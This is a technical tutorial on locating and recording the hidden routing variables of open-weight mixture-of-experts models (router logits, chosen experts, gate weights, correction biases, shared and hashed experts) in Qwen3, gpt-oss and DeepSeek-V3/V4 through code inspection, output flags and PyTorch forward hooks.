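# Exposing hidden routing variables in open-weight models by modifying the forward pass

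## What a forward pass computes and what a model returns

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run after accepting the licence. Running the model means performing forward passes. In each pass, the program sends a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers and computes a score for every possible next token. The pass also produces a very large number of intermediate values, and the program normally discards almost all of them once the next step has used them.

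Some of the values computed in a forward pass record which parts of the model were chosen to run. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some or all layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and only a few of them run on any given token. A router in each of these layers scores the experts and selects those few. The model's normal output doesn't show which experts the router selected or by how narrow a margin. Researchers who want these values have to modify the program that runs the model, then show that the modified program still runs the same model.

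### Weights, configuration and code

A release usually has three parts. The Chinese company DeepSeek published all three for V3.2-Exp, its experimental 2025 model, under the permissive MIT licence.

The weights are large arrays of numbers, each stored under a name. Hugging Face, which hosts over a million downloadable models, gives an example from DeepSeek-V3 in *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* (2026). One array in the download is named `model.layers.3.mlp.experts.255.gate_proj.weight`, and 255 others hold the corresponding matrices for the other experts in that layer. The configuration is a short list of settings, such as the number of layers, the number of experts and how many experts run per token. It contains nothing that the model learned in training. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE*, the documentation page for a family of MoE models from Alibaba, a model built from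 its configuration alone has the architecture but not the weights. The modelling code defines the computation that uses the weights and configuration. It specifies which array multiplies which vector, in what order, and what happens in between. An array's name only hints at its role in that computation.

Different programs can run the same weights. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide to its open-weight gpt-oss models, lists a plain implementation in PyTorch (the standard framework for neural networks), a faster one in Triton (a language for GPU programs) and another in vLLM (an engine for serving many users at once). OpenAI published the first two and checked the third. OpenAI also warns developers that they will have to adapt code written for other open models, partly because it published the expert weights only in MXFP4, a compact number format that was still fairly new.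 The EasyDeL library implements Alibaba's Qwen3 models in JAX, another framework.

The nearest thing to a common reference is Hugging Face's *Transformers* library, which aims to reproduce each model "as closely as possible" to the original. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the library has over 400 architectures, and inference engines can increasingly use its model definitions instead of writing their own. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) requires the core logic of each model to be in a single file that a person can read from top to bottom, which helps anyone who wants to alter a forward pass.

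Two programs that load the same weights should compute the same function, but nothing enforces this. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported an error in the rotary position embedding in its own demonstration code for V3.2-Exp. This step marks a token's place in the text by rotating pairs of entries in a vector. One convention pairs neighbouring entries, and another pairs each entry in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. Two of the model's modules needed different conventions, and the code used the wrong one in one module. Both conventions yield a vector of the same length, so the mistake does not crash the program. DeepSeek said only that it could have degraded performance. Outsiders who rewrite the same code should expect to make some mistakes of this kind, since the model's own developer published one.

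Correct implementations of the same model can produce slightly different outputs. According to Hugging Face, the Transformers library can run a model's experts with any of three interchangeable routines. One loops over the chosen experts and serves as the reference for correctness, while the other two batch the work for speed. All three are mathematically equivalent, but they do the arithmetic differently and computers round at each step, so the last digits may not match.

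### One token through the network

Take Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and 30.5 billion parameters. The first step looks the token up in a table with 151,936 rows, one for each entry in the vocabulary, and fetches a vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this stream central to the way interpretability researchers describe transformers. With $h$ for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

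$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h')).$$

$\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention is the only step in which a token receives information from other tokens. The layer compares the token with itself and each earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. $F$ then processes each token separately. An ordinary ("dense") model applies the same feed-forward network to every token, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B $F$ is an MoE layer.

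After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into 151,936 output logits, one raw score per vocabulary entry. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The program picks the next token, appends it to the text, and runs another pass.

Layers pass information to one another only through the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found features that some layers wrote to small subspaces of the stream and later layers read. A router also reads from the stream, so its choice can depend on anything earlier layers wrote there, including information about other words in the text. The same word can therefore go to different experts in different sentences.

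### The mixture-of-experts layer

Let $x = \mathrm{Norm}(h')$ be the vector that enters the MoE layer, and let the layer have $n$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_n$. The router is a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. It computes

$$s = Wx,$$

a list of $n$ router logits. The layer ranks the experts by score and keeps the best $k$. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, write the chosen set for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ as $I_{\ell,t}$, an unordered subset of $\{1, \dots, n\}$ with exactly $k$ members. For one token at one layer, $I$ is enough. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer's output is

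$$y = \sum_{i \in I} g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where the gate weights $g_i$ set how much each chosen expert contributes.

There are two common ways to get the gate weights from the logits, and ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, set them side by side. The first takes a softmax over all $n$ experts and uses the resulting probabilities $p_i$ as they stand. The second divides the chosen probabilities by their sum, so that the gate weights add up to one:

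$$g_i = p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in I} p_j} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{s_j}}.$$

The last expression is a softmax over the chosen experts alone, which is how gpt-oss does it, according to Hugging Face.

Suppose a layer has four experts, keeps two, and computes the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer keeps the first two experts. Their gate weights are 0.64 and 0.24 under the first rule, and 0.73 and 0.27 under the second. The difference between the rules is modest here, but it grows as the scores become more equal. With 128 experts, eight chosen and all scores nearly equal, the gate weights under the first rule sum to only about 0.06, and the layer's output shrinks accordingly. ElKady and colleagues give this as the reason for renormalising.

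In Qwen3's configuration file, the true-or-false setting `norm_topk_prob` switches between the two rules, so the same weights define two different functions depending on its value. The documented defaults are not a reliable guide to such values. The documentation page gives 24 layers as the default, but the model it describes has 48.

The selection margin measures how close the choice of experts was. It is the gap between the lowest score among the chosen experts and the highest score among the rest. In the example, the margin is 1 in logits and about 0.15 in probabilities, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Ranking by logits or by probabilities always selects the same experts, because a softmax preserves order. However, some model families adjust the scores before ranking them, so it helps to have a separate term, selection scores, for the numbers that the layer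 ranks.

Routers make up only 0.04% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters. Each of the 48 layers has a router matrix with 128 × 2,048 entries, for a total of 12.6 million parameters. The experts hold nearly all the rest. Each expert consists of three 2,048 × 768 matrices, or about 4.7 million parameters, and each layer has 128 experts, for a total of 29 billion parameters. Only 384 of the 6,144 experts run for a given token. Their parameters and the 1.5 billion outside the experts add up to the 3.3 billion "active" parameters that Alibaba advertises.

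### What a call returns

A program that calls this model through Transformers gets back one object with named fields. By default, the object contains the output logits and a cache of keys and values, the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, so that the next pass doesn't have to recompute them. It includes a training loss only if the caller supplies the correct answers. The caller can request some other quantities by setting flags, and Hugging Face's *Model outputs* explains that a field is `None` if the caller didn't request it. Several quantities in the MoE layer have no field.

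| Quantity | Amount per token in Qwen3-30B-A3B | In the returned object? |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 151,936 numbers | Yes |
| Keys and values | 384 vectors | Yes, as the cache |
| Residual stream after the embedding and each layer | 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers | On request |
| Attention weights | 1,536 lists, one weight per position | On request |
| Router logits | 6,144 numbers | On request |
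| Vector that enters each router | 48 vectors of 2,048 numbers | No |
| Chosen experts | 384 indices | No |
| Gate weights | 384 numbers | No |
| Outputs of the chosen experts | 384 vectors of 2,048 numbers | No |

Convention explains better than size why the default output omits the router logits. Developers use them in training to compute a penalty that keeps the load spread across experts, and the documentation page for Qwen3 advises against returning them at inference. They take up only about 4% of the space of the output logits, which the call does return. The same page is inconsistent about which flag returns the router logits, listing `output_router_logits` among the inputs but describing the returned field as depending on `output_router_probs`.

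The names of the requested fields can also be misleading. Multiplying the returned residual stream by $W$ does not give the router logits, because the router's input is $\mathrm{Norm}(h')$, a vector from the middle of the layer, while the returned values come from the layer's end. Hugging Face also warns that the last of the returned hidden states may not equal the field named `last_hidden_state`, since some models normalise one and not the other.

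When the model generates text, each pass after the first normally covers only the newest token, because the cache supplies the rest. Recording the routing for a whole answer therefore requires collecting it from many passes, or from a single later pass over the finished text. The later pass should in principle give the same choices because, as Nuriyev and Kulp note, routing is deterministic for a fixed preceding text, up to floating-point error.

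All of these values are hidden only because the program computes them without returning them. Anyone with the weights, the code and enough hardware can modify the program to return them. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, because they can only send text to a company's server and get text back. They cannot confirm that the model has a router, let alone read its scores. For example, Hugging Face can report only a long-standing rumour that ChatGPT runs on an MoE model, whereas the architecture of gpt-oss, from the same company, is public down to the number of experts.

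### Two questions about any modified model

Changing the program to expose a hidden value may also change the function the model computes. DeepSeek's rotary fault shows how a program can load the right weights and run without reporting an error, yet compute something else. For gpt-oss, OpenAI suggests comparing benchmark results with the published ones, and regards similar scores as a sign that an implementation is probably correct. This is weak evidence for routing research, since an average score can stay about the same while many individual tokens go to different experts.

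The other question is whether the recorded number is the one the model uses. Hugging Face's *OLMoE*, the page for another open MoE model, describes the returned field as "Raw router logits (post-softmax)", and the Qwen3 page has the same label, but a value cannot be both a raw logit and a post-softmax probability. If the field holds probabilities and a researcher takes them for logits, a second softmax turns the 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 of the earlier example into 0.36, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20, which makes a clear preference for one expert look like almost none. The ranking does not change, so checking that the right experts came out on top would miss the mistake. A researcher can easily test whether the values are non-negative and sum to one, but that test does not show whether the layer ranks experts by these values or by some adjusted version of them.

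A program that leaves every calculation alone but saves the wrong variable gives outputs identical to the original's, down to the last bit, and a false record of the routing. A program with the rotary fault may save exactly the gate weights it used, but those weights belong to a slightly different model. Comparing outputs can test only whether the program computes the same results as the original. To check that it saves the right variables, someone has to read the modelling code and find the ones that pick the experts and enter the sum for $y$.

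## Finding the routing variables in the architecture code

The search starts in the configuration file, which lists most of the settings that affect routing. The next step is to find the MoE block in the modelling code and follow each tensor (an array of numbers) from the router's input to the summed output. It helps to record, at every step, the tensor's shape, its numerical precision and the line after which the program discards it. Documentation can help the reader find their way around, but it disagrees with the code fairly often, and only the code determines what the model computes.

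### From the configuration to the MoE block

vLLM has a routine that picks experts for many different models, and its arguments make a useful checklist because they come close to defining a routing rule. Besides the router logits and the number of experts to choose, vLLM passes the routine a scoring function, a correction bias (a number added to each expert's score before ranking), two settings for groups of experts, a scaling factor, and a switch for renormalising the gate weights. There is also a slot for a custom function, for models whose rule doesn't fit.

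These settings have different names in different model families. The number of experts is `num_experts` in Qwen3, `num_local_experts` in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and `n_routed_experts` in DeepSeek-V4 (2026). Hugging Face's documentation page *GptOss* describes `num_local_experts` as the number on each device, although the default of 128 is the total per layer. According to the same page, the defaults roughly match the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They specify 36 layers and 128 experts per layer, but Nuriyev and Kulp, who ran that model, report 24 and 32. The configuration file that comes with the weights is therefore the one to read.

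The configuration also shows which layers contain experts. In Qwen3, a `decoder_sparse_step` of 1 means that every layer is normally an MoE layer. DeepSeek-V4 has a list, `mlp_layer_types`, with one entry per layer.

Some configuration settings have no effect. When Hugging Face's developers added DeepSeek-V4 to Transformers, they ran a script to find settings the modelling code never reads, and it found six. Their notes, reproduced in SemanticDiff's *Add DeepSeek V4*, include `norm_topk_prob` in that list. V4's router always normalises its weights, so changing this setting does nothing. The setting does matter in Qwen3, but its default can be misleading. Hugging Face lists the default as false, while Together AI, documenting its own implementation, notes that Qwen3-MoE uses true.

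Searching the code for `num_experts_per_tok` usually leads straight to the MoE block. In *llmcompressor.modeling.qwen3_moe*, which is part of LLM Compressor, a tool for shrinking models, the Qwen3 block stores this setting as `top_k` and the router as `gate`. This adapted block can send every token to every expert for calibration. When it does, a record of which experts ran will list all 128 for every token, so it helps to check which class the program has loaded.

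Searching for "gate" also turns up weights that aren't part of the router. In Qwen3, `mlp.gate.weight` is the router matrix, but `gate_proj` is a matrix inside each expert's own network and isn't used for routing. DeepSeek's original names for V4's weights also include `wgate`, which belongs to attention.

Names can also change when the model is loaded. DeepSeek stores V4's correction bias as `gate.bias`, and Transformers renames it `e_score_correction_bias` on loading. During development, a fault in the renaming rules left some attention weights unloaded, so the program used random values in their place and generation produced NaN ("not a number"). A correction bias that stayed at zero could be much harder to notice than that obvious failure, because the model might still write fluent text while sending many tokens to different experts.

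In the header of the gpt-oss modelling file, Hugging Face (2025) warns that a script generates the file from a shorter "modular" file and will overwrite manual edits. The generated file is easier to read, but lasting changes have to go into the modular one.

### Following the tensors

Qwen3-MoE has one of the simplest routers. For a batch of $T$ tokens, the block in Qwen3-30B-A3B does roughly this:

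```
logits = x @ W.T               # T × 128   router logits
probs  = softmax(logits)       # T × 128
g, I   = top_k(probs, 8)       # T × 8     values and expert indices
g      = g / sum(g)            # T × 8     if norm_topk_prob is true
y      = sum of g_i * E_i(x)   # T × 2048  over the experts in I
```

The program discards everything except `y` when the function ends, unless the caller has requested the router logits.

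Real code is harder to follow because it reuses names. In Together AI's version, `routing_weights` first holds all 128 probabilities, then the eight largest, then the same eight after renormalisation. The values a program records therefore depend on where in the code it saves `routing_weights`. Their shape shows whether there are 128 probabilities or eight, but renormalising doesn't change the shape, so only the sum shows whether the eight have been renormalised.

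The router logits have one row for each of the $T$ tokens in the whole batch, so a researcher who runs several texts together has to split the rows by text afterwards. Hugging Face's documentation for gpt-oss instead describes separate dimensions for text and position, so printing the shape is safer than trusting either description.

The call to the experts is often the best place to look. According to LLM Compressor's documentation, a gpt-oss layer calls `experts(hidden_states, router_indices, routing_weights)`, where `router_indices` is the chosen set $I$ and `routing_weights` contains the gate weights $g$. vLLM gives the same argument order for Transformers models in general. The choice of experts is final by this point, however complicated the rule that produced it. The call does not include the selection scores, so the reader has to go back into the router to find out how close the choice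 was.

The routing rule can't be identified from the form of the router's output either. The Kempner Institute's *Routers*, a documentation page for a training library, describes one router in the style of Mixtral (an earlier MoE model from Mistral) and another in the style of DeepSeek-V3. Both return a table of weights and a table of indices, each with $k$ columns, and the same expert code works with either router.

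### Rules for choosing and weighting experts

Mixtral and Qwen3-MoE both follow the rule in the code above: softmax, top $k$, renormalise. Their selection scores are the softmax probabilities.

gpt-oss adds a bias vector to the router, so its logits are $s = Wx + b$. It picks the four highest logits and then takes a softmax over those four alone, which for the same logits gives the same gate weights as Qwen3's procedure. The order of operations still matters to anyone looking for variables, since a gpt-oss layer never computes probabilities for the experts it passes over. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, handles such variations in one GPU routine. llama.cpp's *topk-moe.cu* defines three switches for it: `use_sigmoid`, `with_norm` and `delayed_softmax`, the last of which moves the softmax to after the selection.

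DeepSeek-V3 separates the choice of experts from their weighting. *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*, a guide with pseudocode, sets out the steps. The layer first passes each router logit through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and then adds that expert's correction bias $b_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}, \qquad c_i = a_i + b_i.$$

DeepSeek calls the $a_i$ affinity scores. The $c_i$ are the selection scores. The layer divides the experts into groups, scores each group from its members' $c_i$, and discards all but the best groups. (In DeepSeek's released code for V3, a group's score is the sum of its two highest selection scores.) From the remaining experts it takes the $k$ with the highest $c_i$. The gate weights then come from the affinities, without the bias:

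$$g_i = \lambda\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \in I} a_j},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor, so the gate weights sum to $\lambda$ and not to one.

The correction bias balances the load across experts. During training, DeepSeek raises it for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for experts that receive too many. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, so it can move tokens between experts without distorting the weights applied to their outputs. The router bias in gpt-oss can have nearly the same name in a checkpoint, but it is part of the logits and changes both the choice and the weights.

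Numerical precision matters most for the correction bias. Large models do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. The training library OLMo-core has a similar bias, and its *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router* suggests about 0.0001 for the setting that controls it. Adjustments that small would often vanish if a program rounded the biased scores to bfloat16. Hugging Face's developers keep DeepSeek-V4's correction bias in 32-bit precision even when the rest of the model runs in a smaller format, and a rewritten router should do the same. "Normalising" the weights can also mean different things. The comments in OLMo-core's code show that the user chooses the norm, and under the L2 norm the squares of the weights sum to one.

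### The same logits under different rules

Suppose a layer has four experts, chooses two, and computes the router logits 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0. For the DeepSeek-V3 rule, suppose also that expert 2 has a correction bias of −0.3, the others have none, and there is no scaling factor.

| Rule | Selection scores | Experts chosen | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-MoE | 0.459, 0.415, 0.102, 0.023 | 1 and 2 | 0.525, 0.475 |
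| gpt-oss | 2.0, 1.9, 0.5, −1.0 | 1 and 2 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without groups | 0.881, 0.570, 0.622, 0.269 | 1 and 3 | 0.586, 0.414 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, one kept | 0.881, 0.570, 0.622, 0.269 | 1 and 2 | 0.503, 0.497 |

Router logits do not fully describe the routing without the correction bias and the rest of the selection rule. Expert 2's logit is 1.4 higher than expert 3's, but the DeepSeek-V3 rule without groups chooses expert 3 instead. Before the bias, expert 2's score is 0.870, close behind expert 1's. The bias lowers it to 0.570, which is 0.053 below expert 3's score.

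Choosing experts by group can make the margin negative. In the last row, the layer discards experts 3 and 4 together because their group has the lower total, 0.891 against 1.451. The last expert chosen has a selection score of 0.570, while the discarded expert 3 has 0.622. A margin computed over all four experts is therefore −0.053, which looks like a bug in the recording program. Recording two gaps is more informative. The first is between the last group kept and the first one dropped, and the second is between experts within the remaining groups.

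It is just as easy to mistake selection scores for gate weights. In a version of the example with no groups, a bias of +0.3 on expert 3 and no bias on expert 2, expert 3 has the highest selection score, 0.922, and the layer chooses it together with expert 1. Its gate weight is only 0.414, because the gate weights exclude the bias. Normalising the selection scores would give expert 3 a weight of 0.512 and make it look like the larger contributor to the output, when expert 1 is.

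### DeepSeek-V4 and its lookup table

DeepSeek changed the rule again in V4. According to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the affinity is now the square root of a softplus,

$$a_i = \sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{s_i})},$$

and there is no longer a limit on how many machines a token's experts can occupy. V3's groups imposed that limit, so V4 has no groups. The correction bias remains. MindStudio's *deepseek v4 adaptation design*, a Chinese-language document for developers, confirms that the gate weights still come from the scores before the bias.

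Unlike a sigmoid, this function has no upper bound, so the same bias has a different effect. With the four logits above, the affinities are 1.458, 1.428, 0.987 and 0.560. A bias of −0.3 lowers expert 2 to 1.128, which is still higher than expert 3's 0.987, so the layer chooses experts 1 and 2 and weights them 0.505 and 0.495 before scaling. Comparing the size of correction biases across models is therefore not very meaningful unless the models share a scoring function.

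DeepSeek replaced the dense layers at the start of V4 with MoE layers that, unlike the later ones, use hash routing, in which a fixed function of the token's ID determines the experts. Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists these layers as `hash_moe` in the configuration and gives three as the default number. The function is a table, `tid2eid`, which comes with the weights. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* specifies one row per vocabulary entry and one column per chosen expert, which gives 129,280 rows of six expert numbers with the default settings.

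The learned router still runs in these layers, but it only sets the gate weights. In FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, each listed expert's weight before scaling is its affinity divided by the sum of the listed experts' affinities. If the table assigned experts 2 and 4 to the token in the example, their weights would be 0.718 and 0.282, even though the router gives expert 1 the highest logit and expert 4 the lowest.

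With hash routing, a given token goes to the same experts in every sentence. The chosen set therefore contains no information about context, and a researcher can read it from the lookup table without running the model. There is no selection margin, because the layer never ranks the experts. A study of whether experts specialise by meaning should exclude these layers, since it would find a perfect dependence on the token that the developers built in. The layers also need the token IDs, which the code has to pass down through the network, so the lookup can't work if a researcher feeds in edited embedding vectors instead of IDs.

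Even the vector that enters V4's router takes some work to find. V4 replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams, four by default. Before each MoE block, a small module mixes the streams into one vector, using weights that depend on the input. In Transformers, the module returns this vector as `collapsed`, where the path to the router starts. An older version of NVIDIA's implementation used plain averaging as a stopgap and had not yet implemented part of the attention. Such a version may have every variable in the expected place, but its router receives different inputs from the router in DeepSeek's model.

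Summaries of V4 can mislead on smaller points. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* describes hash routing as a substitute for softmax routing, but V4's other layers do not use softmax routing either. The scaling factor also depends on the version. Hugging Face's documentation gives a default of 1.5, which follows the smaller V4-Flash, while a copy of V4-Pro's configuration on Hugging Face has 2.5.

### Shared experts

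Many MoE layers also contain shared experts, which process every token whatever the router computes. DeepSeek-V4 has one per layer. In the DeepSeek rule its output enters the sum with a weight of one:

$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in I} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

The shared expert runs on every token without being chosen, so it doesn't belong in a record of the routing. It can still end up there because some fast implementations treat it as one more routed expert. FlashInfer can append it to the list of chosen experts under the first unused number, which is 256 when there are 256 routed experts numbered from 0. FlashInfer gives it a weight of one divided by the scaling factor, so that multiplying by the factor later brings the weight back to one. A researcher who didn't know this would count seven experts per token in V4-Flash instead of six, and one of them would seem to respond to every input.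 vLLM has a similar option for AMD's GPUs.

Inkling, another MoE model that vLLM can run, has shared experts, which vLLM calls "sink" experts, whose gate weights vary from token to token. The router computes a logit for each sink alongside the routed experts, but the sinks don't take part in the selection. The layer passes the routed experts' logits through a sigmoid, adds a selection bias and takes the top $k$. To get the gate weights, it divides the unbiased sigmoid score of each chosen expert and sink by the sum of those scores, then multiplies the results by a scaling factor. Suppose the four-expert layer had one sink with a logit of 1.0, and expert 2 had its bias of −0.3. The layer would choose experts 1 and 3 and weight them 0.394 and 0.279 before scaling, with 0.327 for the sink. A larger sink weight reduces the chosen experts' contribution, so the routed weights cannot be interpreted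 without the sink weight.

vLLM's code for Inkling shows in a small space what the reader has to note at each line:

| Tensor | Columns per token | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate logits, in 32-bit precision | Routed experts, sinks and padding | Local variable, gone when the function ends |
| Indices and weights from the selection | $k$ chosen experts, then the sinks | Split into a routed part and a sink part |
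| Routed part, stored as `_routed_sel` | $k$ | Reset to `None` before the function returns |
| Sink weights | One per sink | Passed to the sink experts, not stored |

The padding exists because vLLM rounds the number of columns up to a multiple of eight. A comment in the code describes the extra columns as junk. vLLM fills the corresponding rows of the router matrix with zeros, so the logits in these columns should be zero, which a sigmoid turns into 0.5. A program that ranks every column could therefore select an expert that doesn't exist whenever the real experts score low. `_routed_sel`, in the third row of the table, is empty by the time the forward pass ends, so the routing can't be read from it afterwards.

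vLLM's developers wrote this code for one particular model, and it stops with an error if the configuration asks for another scoring function or a different order of normalisation. For a reader this is better than DeepSeek-V4's unread settings, since a mismatch can't pass unnoticed.

### Other discrete choices in the forward pass

Experts are not the only thing that a model selects by ranking scores. Some of DeepSeek-V4's attention layers also select which parts of the earlier text a token can attend to, and the code for this has much the same structure as a router. These layers first compress the stored keys and values, so that there is one entry for every four tokens. A component called the lightning indexer then scores each entry $b$ for the current token $t$. In *DeepSeek-V4* the score is

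$$u_{t,b} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\; q_{t,h} \cdot k_b),$$

where $h$ runs over the indexer's heads (64 by default), $q_{t,h}$ is a query vector computed from the current token, $k_b$ is the entry's key, and $w_{t,h}$ is a weight that also depends on the current token. The layer keeps the entries with the highest scores, 512 by default, and runs ordinary attention over them together with the most recent tokens.

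Here too, the scores $u_{t,b}$ determine which entries are kept, and a separate computation then sets the attention weights that enter the output. Recording only the attention weights would show how the model divided its attention among the 512 selected entries, but not how close the next entry came to being selected. DeepSeek runs the indexer's arithmetic in a 4-bit format, so a reimplementation in higher precision may well select different entries near the cut-off.

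Short test prompts won't show any of this, because the selector has room for 512 entries, one per four tokens, and excludes nothing until the text reaches roughly 2,050 tokens. At the start of a text there are no complete entries yet, and Hugging Face's version fills the empty places with −1, which an analysis has to remove before counting. Mapping an entry back to the text also takes some work, because entries are four tokens apart but each normally draws on eight, so the compression windows overlap.

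In this part of the code, the columns of the attention mask (the table of positions a token can attend to) stand for slots in the list of selected entries, not the entries themselves, so the mask doesn't directly show which entries were selected. Hugging Face supplies a script that maps the slots back to entries and prints the indexer's picks for each token. Other layers of the same model compress the text far more heavily, by default 128 tokens to an entry, and have no selector, so the first step is again to check the configuration's list of layer types.

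## Reading values through output flags, hooks and tracing

A researcher who knows which variables to record can often read them without editing the modelling code. Output flags return a few quantities that the library's developers selected. Forward hooks capture the input and output of any module, and source tracing captures values inside a module's function. Methods that reach deeper into the code depend more on details that can change between releases.

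### Output flags

Setting `output_router_logits=True` adds a `router_logits` field to the model's output, with one tensor per MoE layer. Hugging Face documents the flag for Qwen3-MoE, OLMoE and Microsoft's PhiMoE, and leaves it off by default in all three.

The flag works through hooks that the library attaches automatically. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, a guide for developers who add models to Transformers, describes a dictionary called `_can_record_outputs`, in which each model class maps its optional output fields to the submodules that produce them. In the modelling file for Qwen3-MoE, Hugging Face (2025) maps `router_logits` to the first of three values that the router returns. The MoE block discards this value after the router returns it, and passes only the other two, the gate weights and the indices of the chosen experts, to the experts.

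This hardly matters for Qwen3-MoE. The layer picks the eight highest scores, so a researcher can repeat the top-k step on the returned values to recover the chosen experts and the margin. Hugging Face also supports the flag for Hy3, a Tencent model, but the same step can pick the wrong experts there because Hy3 ranks its experts by biased sigmoid scores, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Hugging Face's developers drafted an option, `output_moe_routing`, that would return the routing itself. According to Hugging Face's *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe*, they withdrew it because it intruded on the modelling files of many models, and documented a way to patch the router instead.

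The returned field is easy to misread. The Qwen3 block sends every token in the batch to the router, including the padding that fills out shorter texts, so an analysis must remove the padding rows. Dense layers have no router, so in a model that mixes dense and MoE layers, the fifth tensor may not belong to the fifth layer. Reading fields by position is also risky, because Hugging Face skips empty fields when the returned object is indexed by number. On a plain call, `out[1]` is the cache, but turning the flag on fills a field for the training penalty ahead of the cache and shifts the numbering. Using `out.router_logits` avoids this problem.

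The hooks also depend on the exact class of each submodule, so they may never run if a researcher swaps in a different router class. Hugging Face keeps a registry of such replacements, and the usual loading function uses it to update the hooks, but someone who builds a model by hand has to call `patch_output_recorders`.

Before February 2026, Transformers handled these flags by replacing the forward function of each relevant submodule on every call and restoring the original afterwards. If two threads ran the model at the same time, they interfered with each other. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, describes the outputs collected this way as "fully random". Cyrilvallez, one of the library's developers, replaced the mechanism with hooks that Transformers installs once and activates only when a caller sets a flag. Collecting attention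 weights with these hooks raised the time for a short pass through Llama 3.1 8B only from 33.3 to 34.1 milliseconds. The developers did not add the fix to version 4, so routing data gathered through flags on a multi-threaded server running that version may be unreliable.

### The flag during generation

The flag is least dependable during text generation. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Evalutation of expert router logits simultanous to generation*, a user tried to get text and router logits from a small PhiMoE model in one call, and the program stopped because one tensor had 32 rows and another had 30.

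The error came from the load-balancing penalty used in training, which the model also computes when the flag is on, though the user hadn't asked for it. The penalty function needs router logits for the whole text, but with the cache on, each pass after the first covers only the newest token. With 32 layers and one new token, the function received 32 rows of logits and an attention mask covering the whole text so far. It estimated the number of layers by dividing the number of rows by the length of the text and rounding down.

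At five tokens, the function computes 32 / 5, rounds down to six layers, and builds a mask with 6 × 5 = 30 rows. A long reply in the thread describes the mechanism correctly but mistakes the 30 for the length of the text. The prompt was "Hello world!", so the loop would have failed long before it reached 30 tokens. The Qwen3-MoE file also passes the router logits and the attention mask to the same kind of function whenever the flag is on. For Mixtral, Hugging Face switched the flag off during generation, in a change called *Disable Mixtral `output_router_logits` during inference*. That prevents the crash, but the caller gets no router logits.

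The simplest workaround is to run a single pass over the full text after generation finishes, with the flag on. The user tried something similar, but their second pass covered only the prompt, so it would have missed the routing for the answer. Another option is to call the inner model, `model.model` in Qwen3-MoE, which collects the router logits without computing the penalty. Hugging Face never computes the penalty for Hy3, so this crash shouldn't occur with that model.

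The user had a worse problem, which the program reported only in a note during loading. The downloaded file stored each router matrix as `mlp.gate.weight`, but the model class expected `mlp.router.weight`, so Transformers ignored the stored matrices and filled all 32 routers with random numbers. The workaround returned router logits of the right shape, but they did not reflect the routing that Microsoft had trained. The reply recommended loading Microsoft's own modelling code, which uses the names in the file.

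### Forward hooks

PyTorch lets a user attach a function, called a hook, to any module. A forward hook runs after the module and receives its inputs and output, while a pre-hook runs before the module and receives only the inputs. If a forward hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the module's output; otherwise the computation continues unchanged.

The following code records the router in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

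```python
records = {}

def make_hook(layer):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        scores, weights, experts = output
        records[layer] = {
            "x":       inputs[0].detach().cpu(),  # T × 2048
            "scores":  scores.detach().cpu(),     # T × 128
            "weights": weights.detach().cpu(),    # T × 8
            "experts": experts.detach().cpu(),    # T × 8
        }
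    return hook

handles = [layer.mlp.gate.register_forward_hook(make_hook(i))
           for i, layer in enumerate(model.model.layers)]
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**batch)
finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
```

For a single text, `records[5]["experts"][17]` holds the eight experts for token 17 in layer 5, counting both from zero. `make_hook` gives each hook its own layer number. The last two lines remove the hooks, which would otherwise stay on the model and keep collecting data in the next experiment.

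The code captures three quantities that the flag leaves out: the vector that enters each router, the chosen experts and the gate weights. It can also show whether the returned scores are logits or probabilities. The documentation doesn't make this clear, and neither does the modelling file for Qwen3-MoE, because its router class inherits everything from an older model's. To check, a researcher can multiply `x` by the router matrix and compare the product with `scores`. The scores are raw logits if the two agree up to rounding, and probabilities if they agree only after a softmax is applied to the product.

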